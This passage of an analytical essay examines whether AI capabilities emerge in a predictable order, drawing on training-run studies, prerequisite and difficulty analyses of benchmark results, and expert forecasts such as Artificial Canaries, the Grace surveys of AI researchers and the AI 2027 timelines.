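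In the artificial task, the model had to compute 16 separate outputs, each from three of 16 input digits. The outputs were equally common and similar in difficulty, and none depended on another. The model learned them one at a time in sudden jumps, and the order changed with the random start. When two skills are this alike in frequency and difficulty and neither depends on the other, which one comes first in the next run can't be predicted from even a perfect record of the last.

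### From small models to later systems

The tasks in these studies are far simpler than any dangerous capability, and the largest model that Liu and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters. Their lowest correlation, 0.64, was between that model and the smallest one. If agreement keeps falling as the difference in size grows, the order in a small model would poorly predict the order in a very large one. But the two largest OLMo-2 models correlated at 0.93, so the order may become stable once models are big enough to learn most of the tasks.

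*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked the order of internal changes, rather than skills, across model sizes. It measured how many independent directions a model's internal activity uses on each of seven benchmarks. The ranking of the benchmarks was identical in models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and almost identical at 2.8 billion. For one hard task, this measure dipped and recovered well before the 2.8-billion-parameter model could do the task. No such early signal appeared for the seven standard benchmarks. These signals could eventually help forecast what a model will learn next, but they may not appear for other tasks.

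Reinforcement learning could change the order considerably. Liu and colleagues studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict general text. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a set of problems and reward the model for solving them. A model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from, so component skills that were only helpful in pretraining might become close to essential. But if developers reward a model for attacking software and not for repairing it, attack will probably improve first, whatever the two skills have in common.

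The order across years is harder still to predict. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, longer training, more data and larger models all add skills from the same list in the same order. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this theory to models trained on the same text several times. If the theory is right, the tasks that emerge late in today's runs would be the ones that only larger, later models can do well, and one run would show roughly what to expect from the next few generations. But the list depends on how often each skill is useful in the training text, and developers keep changing the text. They also change the design of the models and add new stages of training.

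Researchers could check this by comparing the order in which skills emerge in one early run with the dates on which later models first passed the same tasks. None of these studies does that. The comparison would also need harder tasks than the ones Liu and colleagues used, since a current model can already do nearly all of those.

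## Finished models: whether AI abilities follow human prerequisites

Few developers release checkpoints from their training runs, but test results for finished models are plentiful. These results don't show when a model learned each skill. Comparing them across many models can still show whether abilities come in a fixed order, and in particular whether models that pass a hard task also pass the easier tasks that people have to master first.

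### Guttman scales

A set of tasks forms a Guttman scale if anyone who passes a harder task also passes all the easier ones. The sociologist Louis Guttman developed the idea in the 1940s. On a perfect scale, knowing how many tasks someone passed is enough to work out which ones. Here are invented results for four models, with one violation:

| | Addition | Multiplication | Negative numbers | Linear equations |
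|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Model B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Model C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Model D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Model C handles negative numbers but fails multiplication, which comes earlier on the scale. Swapping the two columns would make model B the exception instead. If these results are reliable, neither task is a strict prerequisite of the other.

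Anthropologists have used Guttman scales to order the traits of societies. In 1957, Linton Freeman and Robert Winch compared 48 societies and found that six traits formed a nearly perfect scale. Money was the most common of the six and writing was the rarest, and a society with writing nearly always had the other five.

### Knowledge space theory

Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in the 1980s, doesn't require tasks to follow a single order. It describes a learner by the set of tasks they have mastered, and a set is allowed only if it includes the prerequisites of every task in it. Suppose that multiplication and negative numbers both require addition, and that linear equations require all three. Four tasks can form 16 different sets. A Guttman scale allows five of them, and this network allows six because multiplication and negative numbers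 can be learned in either order. All four models now fit, including model C.

A network that allows fewer sets makes stronger predictions. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (Steiner and Hochweber, 2026) uses four small maps of school mathematics. Two of the maps have seven tasks each, and seven tasks can form 128 sets. The map for linear modelling allows 23 of these sets, and the map for slope allows 11.

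### Testing models against a school curriculum

Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested whether language models follow the prerequisites in a school curriculum. They gave eight models 4,118 mathematics questions from a dataset that also records the answers of 18,066 students.

The prerequisites came from New York State's mathematics standards, which cover 480 concepts. GPT-4.1-mini matched each question to the concepts it required. Question A counted as a prerequisite of question B if each concept in A came before some concept in B. The average question had 16.4 prerequisites. Read literally, the formula also makes two questions on the same concept prerequisites of each other, so the test may partly measure consistency on similar questions.

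For every correct answer, Cui and colleagues checked whether the same student or model had also answered the prerequisites correctly. These are the results for the students and five of the models:

| | Accuracy | Share of prerequisites met | Correct answers with every prerequisite met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
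| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6% | 79.0% | 20.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 29.9% | 8.2% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is fragmented. Even the best model is far behind the students in the last column, which seems to support this conclusion. But the students and Qwen3 met almost the same share of prerequisites, about 94%, so it is odd that they differ so much in how often they met every prerequisite.

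The number of prerequisites could explain this. If each prerequisite has an independent 94% chance of being right, 5 prerequisites will all be right 73% of the time, but 16 will all be right only 37% of the time. The models answered every question, while each student answered only some. Cui and colleagues don't state how they counted prerequisites that a student never attempted. If they excluded these, the students had far fewer prerequisites to satisfy.

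Another possibility is that students' mistakes cluster. A student who can't divide will fail several division questions together, which spoils fewer lists than the same number of scattered mistakes. That would be real evidence that students' knowledge has more structure, but the published averages aren't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right.

Labelling errors probably don't account for the gap. Cui and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled 79% of them correctly. The gap was similar on those questions alone. Students met every prerequisite for 81.6% of their correct answers, compared with 55.7% for the best model.

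They also tested whether stronger models could answer every question that weaker ones could. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.38. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered about 91% of the questions that Claude got right, compared with 85% expected by chance. Low-, middle- and high-scoring groups of students overlapped almost completely. However, a group counted as knowing the answer to a question if more than half of its members' answers were right. Averaging over thousands of students removes individual slips and gaps, whereas each model was a single test-taker.

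In a third test, Cui and colleagues showed the models three solved prerequisite questions before the real one. This changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by between −0.6 and +0.7 percentage points, and examples on the same concept helped more. They infer that the models match patterns and don't build on prerequisites. But a model that can already answer the prerequisite questions has little to gain from seeing them solved.

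### A common order of difficulty

Models may still follow a different order from the one schools use. In *ZipBench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a way to shrink benchmarks by keeping only the most representative questions. Part of their analysis assumes that each question has a single difficulty for all models, so they checked this assumption on four benchmarks: MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects, and HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense.

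Huang and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from models' answers, then plotted the success rates of 20 models on each benchmark. Every model did well on the easy questions, got worse around some level of difficulty and did badly on the hardest. The models differed mainly in where the drop came, with stronger models dropping at a higher difficulty. They describe this pattern as a Guttman scale with some noise.

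The result is partly circular, because a question that most models fail is rated difficult by definition. But similar curves were not guaranteed. If half the models could answer only the odd-numbered questions and the other half only the even-numbered ones, no ordering would have given all of them similar curves. A greater weakness is that each curve averages over many questions of similar difficulty, which hides cases where a model fails an easier question but answers a harder one.

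### The general factor

Scores on whole benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists noticed over a century ago that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden scores that could account for such a pattern. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, they can apply it to AI by treating tasks as the test items and models as the people taking the test. A single hidden score that accounts for most of the differences between models is called a general factor.

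In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Some of this is progress, since later models score higher on everything, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed that trend. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that the figure was 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. For people, it is usually 40% to 60%.

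Other analyses find more divisions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study that identified three factors across 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed individual questions and also found three factors, but these largely matched the benchmarks the questions came from. Questions in one benchmark share a format as well as a subject, so it is hard to tell which explains the factors.

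Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and when Krakauer added new models to the earlier ones instead of analysing them separately, the share stayed above 90%.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five benchmark scores and found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. This is weak evidence that strength in one area comes at the expense of another, because the method alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders have to add up to about zero. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. For example, the remainders for competition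 mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.59.

A general factor alone isn't enough to predict which tasks models will master first. Scores on two benchmarks can be perfectly correlated even if models reach 80% on one years before the other. A forecaster also needs to know how hard each benchmark is.

### How both findings can hold

These results fit together once we allow for chance. In a simple version of the kind of model that Huang and colleagues use, the probability of a correct answer is

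1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. Suppose it correctly answers a hard question that has 16 prerequisites of difficulty 0. If its mistakes are independent, it will meet 88% of the prerequisites on average, but all 16 only 13% of the time. So a model can fit a common difficulty order exactly and still look incoherent by the strictest measure of Cui and colleagues.

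That measure also rises with accuracy. A model that answered 99% of questions correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would meet all 16 prerequisites about 85% of the time, even if its knowledge had no structure.

The two studies also use different orders. Huang and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' answers, whereas Cui and colleagues take the order from a curriculum for children. A language model may summarise a contract well but miscount the letters in a word. If most models share that weakness, their orders of difficulty can be similar to each other but different from the order for people.

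### Why a tidy order doesn't prove dependency

One thing can regularly come before another without being a prerequisite for it. Money comes before writing on Freeman and Winch's scale, but nobody needs money to write. Similarly, nearly any model that can prove a difficult theorem can also name the capital of France, but it could still prove the theorem if it lost that ability. Models also learned Michaud and colleagues' artificial puzzles in a regular order, although none of the puzzles depended on another.

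The distinction between difficulty and strict prerequisites matters when developers change their priorities. A difficulty ranking should predict the order in which abilities arrive fairly well as long as developers improve all abilities together. If a developer trains a model intensively on one hard task, the model may learn that task before several easier ones, though not before a strict prerequisite.

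As with old inventions, one reliable counterexample is enough to show that a prerequisite isn't strict. For AI, that would be a model that passes the harder task and fails the supposed prerequisite across repeated attempts at varied questions. The study by Cui and colleagues used single attempts, so it doesn't meet this standard. Stronger evidence for a dependency would come from removing the easier skill from a model and seeing whether the harder one disappears.

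### Inferring order from snapshots

Medical researchers often have one sample per patient, which shows the mutations present but not the order in which they appeared. Accumulation models estimate this order from the samples of many patients. They could also estimate the order in which AI abilities appear from pass-or-fail records of finished models.

*HyperTraPS* (Greenbury, Barahona and Johnston, 2019) represents each record as a string of 0s and 1s. For three abilities, 000 means none, 100 means only the first and 111 means all of them. Every sequence starts at 000 and gains one ability at a time. The program searches for the probability of each step that makes the observed records most likely. If the data contain many examples of 100 and 110 but none of 010 or 001, the abilities most likely came in the order first, second, third.

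With L abilities there are L × 2^(L − 1) possible steps, which is 12 for three abilities but 524,288 for sixteen. Estimating each step separately would take far too much data, so one version of the program uses only L² numbers, or 256 for sixteen abilities. They describe how readily each ability appears and how much each of the other abilities raises or lowers its chances of appearing.

The method needs few records when the order is regular. In simulated data with 16 traits, Greenbury and colleagues recovered the outline of a single sequence from 10 records and almost all of it from 50. When half the cases followed one sequence and half followed its reverse, about 20 records were enough to detect both.

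HyperTraPS can find more than one sequence, which is an advantage over methods that produce a single network without loops. Greenbury and colleagues compared the two approaches on 87 ovarian cancer samples with seven possible chromosome changes. Both network methods they tried had an arrow from one change, 5q−, to another, 4q−, and never the reverse. HyperTraPS found routes with either change first, and 4q− came first in 10 of the samples. An equivalent result for AI would show that developers can reach the same ability by different routes.

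However, snapshots of finished models can make a common order of learning look rare. Suppose half of all models gain ability Y before X, but then gain X within weeks. Few finished models would have Y alone, so X would seem to have nearly always come first.

### What a study of AI models would need

An accumulation study of AI would need a fixed list of tasks with a pass mark for each, and enough questions per task that luck rarely decides the result. It would also need many models of middling ability, because a model that passes every task or none gives no information about the order in which abilities accumulate. Public records could supply some of this, since Huang and colleagues list several collections of question-level results.

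The assumptions behind these methods would be harder to satisfy with AI models. *An Algebraic Approach to Evolutionary Accumulation Models* (Renz, Witt and Johnston, 2025) explains that the methods usually assume that samples are independent, that each case starts with none of the features and that no feature is ever lost. AI models often share training data or descend from the same earlier model, so fifty models from five families provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones. Further training can also remove an ability.

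HyperTraPS can account for family relationships if researchers know the family tree. Greenbury and colleagues did this with 395 related tuberculosis samples. A tree for AI models would be harder to draw, because developers often keep their training methods secret and may train one model on the outputs of several others, which gives it more than one parent.

The best test would use held-out data to check whether the accumulation model predicts the next ability each family gains better than a plain difficulty ranking does. Renz and colleagues list uses of accumulation models in cancer, drug resistance, animal tool use and online courses, but none in AI. A study of AI models may exist, but it is not well known.

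### Language models as judges of prerequisites

Language models might instead help draw the network. Steiner and Hochweber tested six models from September 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on their four maps of school mathematics. Each model received a list of tasks and the ones a student had mastered, and had to name every task the student was ready to learn next. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly those tasks.

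| What the models received | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, with an instruction to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| The prerequisites | 96.3% |
| A list of every allowed set of mastered tasks | 98.2% |

The models were good at using a map of prerequisites but much worse at producing one. On the slope tasks, asking them to work out the prerequisites first lowered the score from 36.4% to 25.8%. Listing the tasks in a different order changed about 15% of the answers, though some of this may be ordinary variation between attempts.

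These scores may make the models look worse than they are. The maps come from a Swiss teaching project, and some of their links may reflect the order in which a school teaches topics. A model that left out such a link would lose marks even if students could learn the topics in either order. But for the same reason, a high score would only show that a model had reproduced a curriculum.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?* (Le and Abel, 2025) reports scores that look more encouraging but are weaker evidence. Le and Abel asked 13 models to name the prerequisites of 3,196 job skills and compared the answers with lists from a European skills database. Average similarity ranged from 0.60 to 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they compared the overall meaning of the lists and didn't check individual links. A list of skills that people learn after machine learning could therefore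 score well as a list of its prerequisites, because the topics are closely related.

Forecasters of future AI capabilities most need to get the direction of each link right, but they have no curriculum to check it against. A sensible precaution would be to ask several models about each link, vary the wording, and keep only the links on which the answers agree. This would remove some of the unstable answers, but not mistakes that the models share.

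## Expert maps: predicted AI milestones and what arrived

Experts were guessing at the prerequisites of AI capabilities long before they could ask a language model for them. In one of the earliest guesses, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, argued in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". If strong chess requires much of general intelligence, no program should become a chess champion without being able to do other things too.

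IBM's Deep Blue reached this milestone in 1997, when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue relied mainly on search. A search program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions by features such as which pieces remain, then works backwards to the best first move, assuming both sides always choose well.

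A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means considering about 1.5 million final positions (35⁴). A program can skip lines that a sensible opponent would avoid, in the best case cutting the number to about 2,450 without changing the answer. Deep Blue also had special chips and examined about 200 million positions a second.

A person can consider only a few positions, so they need good judgement about which ones matter. In 1958 the only strong chess players were people, but search turned out to be another way to play well. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took nearly forty, even though the machine needed much less than general intelligence.

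### A map of what deep learning lacked

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) made a much more careful attempt to map what AI would need. They were looking for early warnings of major advances, which they called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. In their method, experts name milestones on the way to some important event, then draw arrows to show which milestones help with which others. A milestone counts as a canary if it has many outgoing arrows or must be reached before something important can happen.

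To illustrate the method, they chose high-level machine intelligence as the event, which they defined as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. The interviewer asked what deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would never be able to do, and what its biggest limitations were. Each limitation became a milestone, so if an expert said that neural networks couldn't reason about causes, "causal reasoning" went on the list.

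In an earlier workshop version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone list 34 milestones. Some are narrow (answering questions about an image), some are very broad (common sense), and some are hard to test at all (conscious perception). The two authors keep each expert's wording and acknowledge that several milestones may be the same problem under different names.

The method calls for a group of experts to draw the arrows together, but here Cremer and Whittlestone drew them alone. An arrow means only that progress on one milestone makes progress on another more likely, so these are helpful prerequisites and not strict ones. Three milestones had enough outgoing arrows to become canaries:

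- **Representations that allow variable-binding.** The system can attach a symbol to something it has learned and reuse it elsewhere, as algebra does with *x*. The arrows lead to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory.** The system can store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. The arrows lead to learning continually, learning from changing data and reinterpreting old data, among others.
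- **Positing unobservables.** The system can use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. This leads to causal reasoning.

Cremer and Whittlestone offered the map as an illustration, not a forecast, and called it "far from definitive". The workshop version had only two canaries, and they added a third, positing unobservables, the following year. This shows how much the choice of canaries depends on who draws the arrows and when. The number of arrows also depends on how finely the milestones are divided. Splitting grammar into three milestones would give variable-binding two more arrows without making it any more important.

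### Which arrows held

Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that researchers could learn how accurate their method is only by trying it and tracking its predictions. They didn't intend this map as a prediction, but enough time has passed to check it.

| Arrow | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-binding → mathematical reasoning | Models prove major theorems, and could do simple algebra years earlier | Held, on an easy test |
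| Variable-binding → grammar | Models write grammatical text, but nobody has agreed how to test their representations | Can't be judged |
| Flexible memory → reinterpreting data | Models revise their answers during a conversation without lasting memory | Failed, if memory has to last |
| Flexible memory → continual learning | Most models stop learning before release | Too early to judge |
| Positing unobservables → causal reasoning | Neither milestone has an agreed test | Can't be judged |

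Mathematical reasoning is the AI milestone that has most clearly arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The following month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing.

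Whether variable-binding came first depends on how it is tested. One reasonable test is following letters through a few substitutions, as in school algebra. Language models could do that years before they proved these theorems, so by this test the two capabilities arrived in the predicted order. But ranking them by difficulty would also have put school algebra before research mathematics.

The definition also requires "abstract, discrete and disentangled representations" inside the system. Without an agreed way to measure these, someone who believes the arrow can treat the proofs themselves as evidence that the system has them, so no result could show the arrow to be wrong.

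The arrows from flexible memory are the strongest candidates for failed predictions. Cremer and Whittlestone reasoned that a system must retrieve and alter stored information before it can reinterpret old data. But a typical language model's parameters don't change after release. If a user corrects a fact halfway through a conversation, the model processes the whole conversation again, including the correction, and produces a new answer. This looks like another route to the same ability, as search was in chess. However, the definition of flexible memory is loose enough that the conversation itself, or an agent's file of notes, could count as one.

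Language models may have got much of the benefit of the milestone "positing unobservables" without taking the step that the experts had in mind. A system that learns from images has to infer for itself that a scene contains five objects or that someone intends to leave, while a language model learns from text in which people have already named numbers and intentions.

Even if an arrow on the map is correct, a canary gives no time to prepare when the milestone it should warn of arrives at almost the same time. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between one milestone and the next. The experts listed grammar, reading comprehension and common sense as separate milestones, but language models improved at all of them through the same training on text.

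### Theorems before freelance work

The map counts mathematical reasoning as a step towards high-level machine intelligence, and so far events fit that order. Models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they still fail at most of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index. The index tests AI agents on real paid projects in trades such as architecture and video animation, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best published score is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

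This seems backwards by human standards, since we would expect someone who can solve a famous open problem to be able to do ordinary office work. The comparison is a little unfair, because the index averages over many trades and a human freelancer needs only one. Few mathematicians could also animate a video or draw up plans for a house.

The two results also use very different thresholds, and the order in which the capabilities arrived depends on how arrival is defined. OpenAI had to solve the Navier–Stokes problem only once, and used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. The index measures how often an agent succeeds. Freelance work would have arrived by October 2025, almost a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, if a single success were enough, but it would not have arrived yet if agents had to succeed on half of all projects.

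A likely reason for the remaining gap is that a computer can check a proof, whereas a client has to judge whether a design is good. Training and search work better when a program can check the results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies a similar idea to software engineering (SWE). It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on fairly difficult software tasks that would take a person years or decades, if the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it forecasts task lengths closer to hours or days.

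One of the 25 experts' milestones, "metric identification", comes close to this distinction. It means finding a measure of success for a complex task, such that improving the measure achieves what people wanted. Such a measure exists in mathematics but not in most freelance work. Metric identification may be the most useful idea on the list, but it was not one of the three canaries, so someone watching only those would have missed it.

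### Surveys as a baseline

Surveys of AI researchers provide a useful comparison because they collect predicted dates without mapping dependencies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI, with at least 24 people considering each task. Ordering the tasks by median predicted date gives a rough difficulty ranking, which is the baseline a prerequisite network has to beat.

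Checking the order requires arrival dates, which are uncertain for many of the tasks. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft II players in 2019, for example, but the survey's standard was beating the best players at least half the time, and it isn't clear that AlphaStar met it. Six of the tasks have a fairly clear first success:

| Task | Median forecast | First success | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
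| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Codex | 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 | 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | ChatGPT | 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | OpenAI's agents | 2026 |

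The last entry counts the 2026 proofs, which is generous because the survey's definition requires a system that produces such proofs routinely and chooses its own theorems. The task still comes last if those proofs don't count.

The forecast order was almost perfect. Only Python and Atari are the wrong way round, and their forecasts were less than a year apart. The rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

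where n is the number of tasks. Two tasks are each out by one place, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35), or 0.94. Yet the dates for the two hardest tasks were wrong by 25 and 33 years. The researchers had a good idea of which tasks were harder but a poor idea of how long the hard ones would take.

The correlation is high partly because the table includes only tasks that AI has done. Folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee had a median forecast of 2022, earlier than every task in the table except poker, but no robot seems to have clearly met that standard. If we add laundry to the list and put it last, the correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.43. With so few tasks, neither number is a reliable estimate of how well the researchers predicted the order.

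The survey from 2023 made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers, with about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. These were among the tasks that the researchers expected to take longest:

| Task | Median wait | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | 2040 |
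| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 |

The task in the bottom row had the latest forecast of all 39, but AI did it within three years with Navier–Stokes, which is a Millennium Prize problem. No robot is known to have wired a new house. Physical work again took longer than researchers expected relative to mathematics. However, Grace and colleagues asked when a well-resourced lab could do each task within a year if it chose to, so the absence of a robot electrician doesn't strictly refute the forecast. A lab might have been able to build one and not tried.

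Experts still disagreed shortly before the proof. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

The surveys show one clear advantage of mapping dependencies. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The occupation milestone should therefore come no later than the task milestone, but its forecast date is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues note that people may have interpreted the questions differently, and that only the question about tasks included an instruction to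 assume no major disruption to science. Still, a forecaster who mapped the dependency between the two milestones would have noticed the conflict.

### A chain from coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario's network is much simpler than Cremer and Whittlestone's and has four milestones in a single line. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that the first milestone would arrive in March 2027 and estimated when the others would follow.

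| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best AI researcher, also faster and in many copies | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
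| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than the best human | April 2028 |

This chain settles the order of all six pairs, but mostly by definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the superhuman coder can't come after the superhuman researcher, because coding is part of AI research. AI research is also a cognitive task, so the superhuman researcher can't come after superintelligence. The forecast is therefore mainly about the gaps between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance of no gap between the first two, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. One reason they give is that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI, as the surveys also suggest.

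Each milestone in the chain also speeds up progress to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that if the first superhuman coder were not yet a superhuman researcher, people would take about four years to close the gap without AI help. They expected the coder to speed up software progress fivefold and the researcher 25-fold. At those speeds, four years of work would take about ten months and two months, respectively. Their simulation raised the speed gradually from the first to the second and produced a median gap of about four months.

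Small errors in such multipliers can change the dates a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, even with the date of the first milestone fixed.

### How the dates moved

Lifland soon lowered the probability of superhuman coders by 2027 in response to feedback, in a May 2025 update to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. A new model that December put full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier one, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

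The new model also replaced the superhuman coder milestone with the Automated Coder. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The old definition required AI coders to work 30 times faster than the company's best human. The changes in date therefore reflect both new evidence and a new threshold, so comparing the old and new dates directly would be misleading.

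Comparing forecasts for the Automated Coder alone avoids that problem. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give these medians:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

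Both medians moved about two years earlier in seven months. The April change came partly from faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo also lowered the standard an AI must meet on those tasks to count as an Automated Coder, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

Then in November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. These forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

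The forecasters' measurements of the overall pace changed too. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, and by November they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

There is a longer record of Kokotajlo's forecasts for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then later to the end of 2030 in January 2026. In the revisions since AI 2027, the milestones have stayed in the same order, as their definitions require.

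Where AI research falls relative to other work is a better test of whether people can predict order, because definitions don't determine the answer. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers from Europe, North America and Asia all expected AI to automate surgery decades before AI research. The median forecasts for these groups ranged from 31 to 46 years for surgeons and from 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will be about 70 years ahead of the earliest median forecast for AI researchers, and will probably arrive before the automated surgeon.

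The chain also contains no safety tools. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher act as its developers intend, but the arrow from coder to researcher doesn't show how long it will take to develop methods for this. Cremer and Whittlestone's list includes interpretability, the ability to understand and change what happens inside a neural network. They treat it as a step towards high-level machine intelligence, so on their map the same advance could both improve safety and increase danger.

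## Software flaws: when attack and defence need the same capability

When the same advance can make AI both safer and more dangerous, one response is to try to change which technologies arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002. He thought people could rarely stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Nielsen (2024) quotes and criticises the proposal in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*.

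The idea is now usually called differential technology development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues restated it for researchers and policymakers outside the small community that had discussed it, and examined when it might be practical. They considered calling it "responsible innovation sequencing", which emphasises order. They also saw merit in a broad definition of technology that includes methods and the design of institutions.

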